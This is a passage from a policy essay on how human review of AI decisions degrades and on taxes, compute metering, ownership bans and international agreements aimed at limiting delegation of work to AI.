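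Reviewers don't always defer, though. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Stevenson's 2018 study of judges in Kentucky who received recommendations from a risk-assessment tool. The judges adjusted their decisions at first but then drifted back towards their old habits, so the tool had little lasting influence. Judges are unusually independent and hard to dismiss for disagreeing with a computer, which may explain much of why they behaved differently from an employee in a claims office.

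*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did better than either when people were more accurate than the AI on their own, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. This makes sense, since reviewers who know more than the system can tell when to overrule it, and those who know less often overrule it when it is right.

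In any task where AI is already more accurate than people, an employer can therefore truthfully say that a human reviewer makes the results worse. Defenders of human review then need a reason other than accuracy, such as the reviewer's power to refuse an unlawful order or people's ability to take the work back later. None of these experiments tested whether human review preserves either.

Reviewers may also find it harder to catch mistakes as the mistakes become rarer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops on checking automated exam marking, where organisers told participants that organisations adopt AI only when it is very good at a task, which makes its remaining errors difficult to spot. Reviewers also get less practice, which may weaken their skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during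 colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the AI arrived and 22% afterwards. The study only compared two periods, so a change in workload or patients could explain part of the fall. In a model described by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, the effect spreads because very accurate AI gives each person less reason to learn, and the shared knowledge that everyone relies on shrinks.

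Even perfect reviewers protect only the decisions they make themselves. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates shoppers who rely on AI assistants while the platform and the sellers both learn to exploit them. The harm fell by 9% to 20% when shoppers ignored the assistant and chose for themselves 10% to 20% of the time, and by 59% when they did so half the time. The simulation favors human review because it assumes that shoppers who ignore the assistant always pick the best product.

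### Making approval harder

Margaret Mitchell's "strategic friction" requires a person to do part of the work, to counter approval by habit. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested a similar idea in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people to make a meal healthier by swapping an ingredient, with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or click to see it. They followed wrong advice less often than those who received it at once with an explanation, but still too often. Participants also liked these versions least. The benefit was greater for people who generally enjoy thinking hard, so friction may help less with reviewers who don't, though they need it most.

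Approving an AI's output has to take effort, as refusing it does. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in an image-labelling task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because agreeing took less effort. Many workplaces unintentionally have the same arrangement, because employees must write a justification to override the system but only have to click to accept its output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a documented reason for agreement too, checking a sample of approvals, and training reviewers with cases the system is known to get wrong.

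Boudreaux describes doing this voluntarily. He writes down his own ideas before asking a model anything, and takes it as a warning when the model's answer is easy to accept. A researcher can spare the extra minutes, but a company that required every employee to do the same would fall behind one that didn't.

### Two thousand cases a day

In an invented example, a reviewer at a benefits office or an insurer works eight hours a day without breaks. She has 2.4 minutes for each case if she handles 200 a day, and 14.4 seconds if she handles 2,000. If reading a file properly takes 12 minutes, she can manage 40 a day, so 200 cases need five reviewers and 2,000 need fifty.

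Suppose a reviewer costs $400 a day and can properly review 40 cases in that time, or $10 a case. If one reviewer signs all 2,000 of a company's daily decisions, the cost falls to 20 cents a case, and the company saves $19,600 a day, or $4.9 million over 250 working days. This company and one that reviews every case properly can both say that a person approved every decision. This can happen without anyone intending to break the rule, if managers raise the daily target a little each year as the software gets faster.

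Something like this has already happened without advanced AI. ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had turned down more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The software only checked whether a test was on an approved list for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payments to doctors. Limits on frontier AI would not affect software this simple.

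AI agents that take many small actions create the same problem faster. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval of each action as already under strain, and the software company in He and colleagues' study found the same with code. The Consensus cites Microsoft's argument that systems should send people only the more consequential or uncertain actions. In the example, if software sent the reviewer 2% of the 2,000 cases, the reviewer would have 40 a day and 12 minutes for each, which is enough to read the file.

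This is probably the best use of one reviewer's time. But the software would then decide 1,960 cases and choose which 40 she saw, which is agenda control. She would never see the mistakes it was confident about unless somebody also sent her a random sample. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the 1,960 would count as solely automated decisions, so a company in the EU would need a contract, a law or consent to justify them. Looking at every file too briefly to be of use might seem legally safer than reading a few properly, although the European guidance is meant to prevent that.

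A rule could instead limit how many decisions one person may approve in a day. The EU similarly limits lorry drivers, normally to nine hours of driving a day, and a device in the cab records the time. As long as inspectors check the records, hauliers can't win business by pushing their drivers past the limit. Software that presents cases to a reviewer already logs when she opens and closes each one, so inspectors could check caseloads in a similar way. They could also plant errors and see how many the reviewers catch. Such a limit would keep 50 people in the office in the example, at a cost of $10 a case. It would therefore work much like a tax on automated decisions, and a company could avoid it by moving the work to a country without such a limit.

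## Taxes and limits on AI use agreed between countries

A country that makes automated decisions more expensive gives companies a reason to move the work abroad. Economists call this leakage, and the usual remedy is for countries to adopt the rule together. Kulveit and colleagues think measures against excessive AI influence need this kind of coordination, but they don't expect the measures to solve the problem of gradual disempowerment.

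*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests limiting AI autonomy in some fields, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI-generated revenue progressively to fund transfers to households and subsidies for human work. Such measures often sacrifice something valuable, and the more they sacrifice, the more companies gain by evading them. If only some countries limit AI, the strongest economies could be the ones whose people have lost the most influence. Limits on AI's influence would therefore mostly be stopgaps, though perhaps important ones while people look for a more lasting solution.

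How long a stopgap lasts depends partly on what officials have to measure. They can check who owns a company much more easily than how much of its work is done by software.

### A tax on automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each task that a firm hands to AI. The rate equals the sales that other firms lose because of the layoff, or ℓ(1 − 1/N) in the notation of their layoff trap. In the example with seven firms, the tax is $15,000 a job, and each firm would automate 35% of its tasks instead of 65%. With a tax on profits, 65% would still be the most profitable choice, because the tax takes the same share of profit however much a firm automates.

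To collect the tax, officials would have to count the jobs that AI has replaced. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think a tax office could do this approximately, because it can demand reports and audit payrolls and purchases. But payrolls don't show who would have worked at a firm without AI. A start-up that never had an accounts department has replaced nobody. An established firm could close its own accounts department, buy the service from the start-up and blame the layoffs on weak demand.

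Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, expect firms to relabel AI as ordinary software or to split into separate companies so that less of their business counts as AI. One answer they consider is to tax whatever a firm markets as AI. That might work for developers, who like to advertise their products as AI, but an insurer could avoid the tax because it doesn't need to tell customers that software reads their claims.

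Many proposals from 2026 avoid the problem by taxing sales of AI, and *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* lists several. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a charge on each token, a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10% surcharge on what customers pay for tokens, and Amodei floated a 3% levy on revenue from models.

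These rates are far too low to stop the race in the example. Even if all of the $15,000 that a firm pays to replace a worker went to the AI provider, a 10% surcharge would add only $1,500, and automation would fall from 65% to 62%. The 3% levy would lower it to 64%. A surcharge would have to be 100% to match the tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose, and 300% if the price of AI fell to $5,000.

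*Position*, the paper in favour of token taxes, also exempts AI that one business sells to another. This follows a standard economic argument that taxing firms' purchases from each other distorts production, which is why value-added tax (VAT) falls on the final buyer. But a firm that replaces its accountants with software is buying from another business. A token tax with this exemption could make up for lost income tax, but it would do almost nothing to slow delegation to AI at work.

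Governments could instead make people cheaper to employ. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxes average about a third of the cost of employing someone, and an employer who switches to software avoids most of them. Cutting these taxes would not require defining AI. South Korea reduced a tax credit for investment in automation, a related step that Faivre and Cen describe as the first "robot tax". They cite research suggesting that it may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs.

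### Metering and rationing inference

A government could also tax or cap the computing that AI uses, measured in tokens, FLOP, hours of chip time or electricity. Model developers and the cloud companies that host their models already record much of this data for billing.

Tokens are a poor unit for a tax. Each developer writes the software that divides text into tokens, so it can reduce the count without changing what the model does. Dave Friedman, another critic quoted in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, says the price per token has been falling about two-hundredfold a year. If that continued, a fixed tax per token set at 10% of today's price would be 20 times the price a year later.

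FLOP are harder to manipulate, but a tax on them would fall as AI became more efficient, even if the AI replaced just as much work. *Position* gives the example of a developer that finds a way to write the same website code with half the computation, which would halve the tax.

*Position* proposes to check token counts in three stages. The cloud company would first try to verify the count from outside the model. If that failed, the developer would pay a standard amount for that type of model, much as Norway taxes oil companies on an official price instead of the one they report. As a last resort, auditors would examine the model's inner workings. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to do the first two stages reliably. A dishonest developer could secretly substitute a cheaper model, or under-report the tokens a model uses while reasoning, which customers never see.

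The biggest gap in such taxes and limits is models that firms run on their own hardware. Barnett points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few are enough to run it. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

MIRI's draft would let anyone keep a cluster of 16 H100s without declaring it. Suppose such a cluster produces 10,000 tokens a second, or 864 million a day. That rate is lower than DeepSeek reported in 2025 for a server with eight similar chips. If a benefits claim takes 20,000 tokens, the cluster can decide 43,200 claims a day, the work of 1,080 careful reviewers deciding 40 each. A meter that covered only declared facilities would not record this use, even if it replaced a thousand officials.

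A firm could also avoid a tax on computing by sending its queries to a datacentre in another country. Governments can prevent this by taxing AI sales where the customer is, so that a sale to a customer in Greece is taxed wherever the servers are. This doesn't work for AI that firms run themselves.

Even with accurate metering, a tax on AI use would restrain the wrong uses first, and might reduce the use of AI companions more than the replacement of workers. Suppose software that replaces a worker uses 100 million tokens a year and saves the firm $35,000, while someone who pays $240 a year to chat with an AI companion uses 20 million. A tax of $50 per million tokens would cost the firm $5,000, and the firm would still replace the worker. The companion user would owe $1,000 and would probably stop. A cap with tradable permits would have the same effect, because the firms that save the most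 on wages could pay the most for permits.

Limiting AI use would also require a great deal of surveillance. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs doesn't. Some proposed taxes could be calculated from the total bill alone. But a government that wanted to restrict particular kinds of delegation would have to know what people and firms were asking AI to do, and that knowledge would give it a new source of power over them.

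### Keeping AI out of ownership and office

The third instrument is a rule about AI's legal status. No major legal system currently lets AI own property in its own name. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting AI legal personhood, and an Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would stop AI from owning property or serving as a company director. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, already requires every director to be a natural person.

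Officials could enforce the rule easily by checking names, since company registers list directors, land registries list owners, and banks must find out who is behind an account. But the rule would also be easy to evade, because a firm can register a person who signs whatever the software recommends. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a limited liability company could continue to exist after its last human member leaves, with an operating agreement that requires it to follow a program. Cryptocurrency doesn't need a registered owner, since whoever holds the key to a wallet controls the money in it, and software can hold a key.

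Firms would lose little from a ban on ownership by AI, because few shareholders want to give their shares to software. Countries could therefore adopt one without much fear of losing business. But a ban that changes so little for firms would hardly slow delegation to AI, because software can choose a company's suppliers and set its wages without owning anything.

A ban would matter more if AI systems later came to control most resources, as in the scenario of absolute disempowerment. If people still legally owned the assets, voters could tax or redistribute them without first taking them from AI systems with rights of their own. The ban would do little to preserve people's influence, but it could make that influence easier to regain.

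Keeping AI out of particular jobs would cost more, because people are slower. A country can reserve the jobs of judge, police commander or benefits officer for people without an international agreement, since courts and police forces don't lose customers to foreign rivals. But a fund that must have a human manager could lose investors to one that trades automatically from another country. A government could respond by barring automated foreign funds from selling to its citizens. The EU similarly requires foreign developers of high-risk AI to appoint a representative inside the EU.

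### What happens at the border

Suppose a product costs 100 to make if people do the work and 80 if AI does it. Country A taxes automation at 20 a unit, so its firms gain nothing by replacing people. Country B has no such tax, and its firms use AI. Leaving aside transport and profit, the lowest price at which firms could sell is 100 in A and 80 in B.

| | Made by people in A | Made by AI in A | Made by AI in B |
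|---|---|---|---|
| Sold in A, no charge on imports | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Sold in A, imports pay 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sold in B, no refund for exporters | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Sold in B, A refunds the tax on exports | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Without a charge on imports, B's firms undercut A's in A's own market. A loses the jobs it wanted to protect and collects no tax, because nobody there makes the product any more. If A charges 20 on imports made with AI, its firms keep their customers at home but still lose those abroad, where they must sell at 100 while B's firms sell at 80.

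Country A can keep its exporters competitive by refunding its AI tax on goods they sell abroad. But an exporter would then pay 80 per unit if it uses AI and 100 if it uses people, so it would automate as it would have without the tax. If A exports 40% of its output, the tax can protect human jobs in at most the other 60%. A could instead pay exporters 20 for each unit made by people. However, World Trade Organization rules prohibit subsidies that depend on exporting, and A's taxpayers would be paying to make goods cheaper in country B.

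If B adopted the same tax, the product would cost 100 everywhere and neither country would need a border charge. Buyers in both would pay 20 more than necessary, which is the kind of sacrifice Kulveit and colleagues mean. But each country could win the other's customers by secretly dropping the tax, and the temptation would grow as AI got cheaper. If making the product with AI cost 50 instead of 80, the tax would have to be 50, and a country that dropped it could undercut the other by 50 instead of 20.

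Lower taxes on employment would avoid much of this. If nearly all of the 100 is the cost of employing people, and a third of that is tax, A could cut the tax by 20. Its firms could then make the product with people for 80 and match B's price in both countries. A could replace the revenue by raising VAT, which governments already charge on imports and refund on exports. But this would raise prices for everyone, including pensioners who gain nothing from the cut. The tax cut would also stop working once AI could make the product for less than about 67, because A would have no employment tax left to cut.

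### Why AI is harder to trace than carbon

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that countries could copy the border adjustments they use for carbon. Customs officers would then need to know how much AI was used to make a product.

Carbon is easier to trace than AI use because making steel from iron ore in a blast furnace releases roughly two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and chemistry limits how far that can fall. An importer who claims a tenth of that amount is obviously lying. Inspectors can compare the claim with the mill's coal purchases, or apply a standard figure if they have no data.

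AI leaves no comparable trace. A steel beam is the same whether people or software planned the mill's production and chose its suppliers. The computing may have happened in a third country, or on a free downloaded model. Even an honest mill would have trouble filling in the form, because it isn't obvious whether an engineer who uses AI to check a design has been replaced.

The amount of computing is also a poor measure of how much influence people have lost. Software may need only a few thousand tokens to choose a company's main supplier, while translating its manuals takes millions. Customs officers could instead assume that a factory with unusually few workers uses AI, but they would then also charge factories that just have good conventional machines.

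### What held other agreements together

Three existing agreements deal with similar problems. In the first, reached in 2021, more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. If a country taxes a company's profits at less than 15%, the company's home country may collect the difference, and if the home country doesn't, other countries where the company operates may. A country that stays out therefore mostly gives up revenue to other countries. The tax is also based on profits, which large companies already report.

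The arrangement weakened when the United States refused to apply it. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised taxes on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. The other members of the G7 agreed to an exemption for American companies, and Congress dropped the proposal. The wider group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026. Other governments may no longer collect the difference on profits that American companies earn elsewhere, though they can still collect it on profits earned in their own countries.

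A tax on domestic firms that replace people with AI would resemble the part that survived. A tax on American companies that sell AI would be easier for Washington to attack. *Position* notes that the United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. Canada withdrew a similar tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks. *Position* suggests that a coalition such as the EU would be harder to pressure than one country.

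This matters most for countries that import AI, because much of the profit leaves the country as licence fees. In the simulations of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, taxes on corporate profits, robots and computing largely miss this money. A levy on AI revenue earned in the country, or on the fees as they leave, reaches it but is also the kind of tax most likely to bring American tariffs.

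The EU's carbon border charge took full effect in January 2026 and covers imports such as steel, cement and aluminium. Importers pay roughly what European producers pay for their emissions, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. The deduction gives other governments a reason to charge for carbon themselves, since otherwise the EU collects the money. The EU can impose the charge because foreign firms want access to its market, and because the charge started with a few bulk materials whose emissions are fairly easy to estimate.

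European exporters, however, have the same problem as firms in country A. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a temporary fund to compensate some of them. It also proposed extending the charge to about 180 products made largely from steel and aluminium, partly because manufacturers could otherwise avoid it by moving a later stage of production abroad. A charge on AI would face this kind of avoidance from the start, since almost any product could involve AI at some stage.

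The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used trade more forcefully. Members stopped buying CFCs, the chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, from countries outside the agreement, and later stopped buying products that contained them. Staying out meant losing customers, and from 1990 poorer countries that joined received money to help them switch to substitutes. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the protocol.

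The members also considered banning imports of products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided that this wasn't feasible. The closest precedent for a border charge on AI-made goods is therefore discouraging.

The protocol succeeded without such a ban because it limited production of the chemicals, which a few companies made. When factories in eastern China broke the rules, scientists detected the emissions in the atmosphere, and China shut production down. The equivalent for AI would be a cap on chip production. A tight cap might slow delegation more than a rule applied to every product that uses AI, but like a meter, it would leave the remaining computing to whoever could pay most.

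### Dependence on the state

Kulveit and colleagues warn that if taxes on AI pay for people's incomes, the state gains power over those people. Solving the economic problem this way shifts the burden onto the state, which has its own reasons to drift away from what people want.

One reply is to give people property instead of benefits. Faivre and Cen describe a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would require large AI companies to make a one-time transfer of shares to start a publicly owned investment fund. But state ownership protects people only partly. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. Residents would have more control if they held the shares themselves, although those who needed money might sell them.

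Not all of these measures replace work with income. An automation tax and the subsidies for human work that Kulveit and colleagues suggest are both meant to keep people employed, and employed people can still strike. *Position* also argues for passing such taxes early, before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens.

However, a government that came to rely on revenue from an automation tax would have an interest in automation continuing. In the example with seven firms, revenue peaks at $5.3 million a firm, with a tax of $16,250 per automated job and 32.5% of jobs automated. A tax of $25,000 would cut automation to 15% but bring in only $3.75 million a firm. A finance minister would probably oppose the higher tax even if voters wanted to keep more people in work. Spending the money on something temporary, such as retraining, would help because permanent services wouldn't depend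 on it.

### Lobbying

Companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to prevent limits on it. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing the law and public opinion. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, perhaps using their own systems to persuade the public, and cites a report of an AI company apparently funding an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. Faivre and Cen list lobbying among the main reasons an AI tax might fail, because companies would help write the definitions and exemptions.

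Writing in Mint, the economist Kaushik Basu calls for a special tax on the largest fortunes, with the proceeds going to people on low incomes, because billionaires who control powerful AI could otherwise become stronger than most governments. But these billionaires would lobby against the tax. Faivre and Cen point out that the US Senate can pass tax laws with a simple majority, whereas most other laws need 60 of its 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so opponents need to win over more senators to block a tax.

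Businesses also have different interests. In the example, a tax of $15,000 per job would leave each firm $3 million worse off than in the trap if the government kept all the money, so firms would have good reason to oppose it. But the tax would raise $5.25 million per firm, so the government could return $3 million of that to each firm as a lump sum, leaving it no worse off, and still have $2.25 million for workers. The AI developers would lose either way, because each firm would buy AI for 350 jobs instead of 650.

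The chemical industry divided in a similar way over CFCs. American producers had opposed regulation, but in 1986 DuPont, the largest, began to support international limits. It expected some regulation anyway, was working on substitutes, and preferred rules that also covered its foreign competitors. Employers who expect their country to tax automation might likewise prefer a treaty. But AI developers, unlike DuPont, have no comparable substitute to sell to a firm that keeps its staff.

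### From a treaty on training to one on use

Even if governments agreed to halt training, they might not be more likely to agree on limiting use. A halt in training gives up future models, whereas a limit on use takes away something that firms and voters already have. They would notice the loss immediately, as users of China's AI companions did.

Limits on AI use would also benefit different people than limits on training. Rulers have as much reason as anyone to fear a superintelligence they can't control, so a dictator might sign a treaty limiting training to protect himself. Limits on use mostly protect people from their own employers and governments, and the governments negotiating those limits are among those that gain from cheap and obedient software.

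In one respect, limits on AI use need less international cooperation than limits on training. A country that keeps people working in its courts, schools and hospitals gets most of the benefit whatever other countries do, and foreign firms can't easily take that work. It needs a treaty mainly for its armed forces and for industries that face foreign competition. Training limits need wider cooperation because a dangerous model built anywhere could harm everyone.

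The use of AI is much harder to see than its development. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks why it would be so hard for the heads of a few AI companies to agree on a pause, when four of them say that AI poses a grave danger and could presumably bring in the other people they need, including China's leader. Even if Grace is right about building AI, the millions of employers who use it could not all meet to agree on limits.

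A training treaty would still help countries tax and limit AI use. *Position* proposes an international register of advanced chips to find firms that run their own models, and MIRI's draft would create something close to one. Barnett recommends limiting chip sales to small buyers and steering them to cloud services so that governments can track the hardware. That would also move more inference to places where it could be metered. A halt would make the rules easier to write as well, because officials could work from a fairly stable list of models. The automation tax would be simpler to set, since Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that it has to rise as AI becomes more productive.

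However, MIRI's draft offers countries the right to keep using AI in return for joining. A government that had accepted inspectors on the understanding that they would not monitor inference could fairly object if they later began to measure it. AI companies that could no longer train new models would depend more on selling access to existing ones, so they would lobby harder against limits on use.

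A training treaty would therefore probably help most with narrow rules that people could notice being broken, such as a ban on AI ownership or a requirement that people run certain public offices. It would help much less with a general tax on automation, which would still depend on what happens inside individual firms. Governments that wanted broader rules would have more bargaining power while negotiating the limit on training than after signing it, but each added demand would make the limit harder to agree on.
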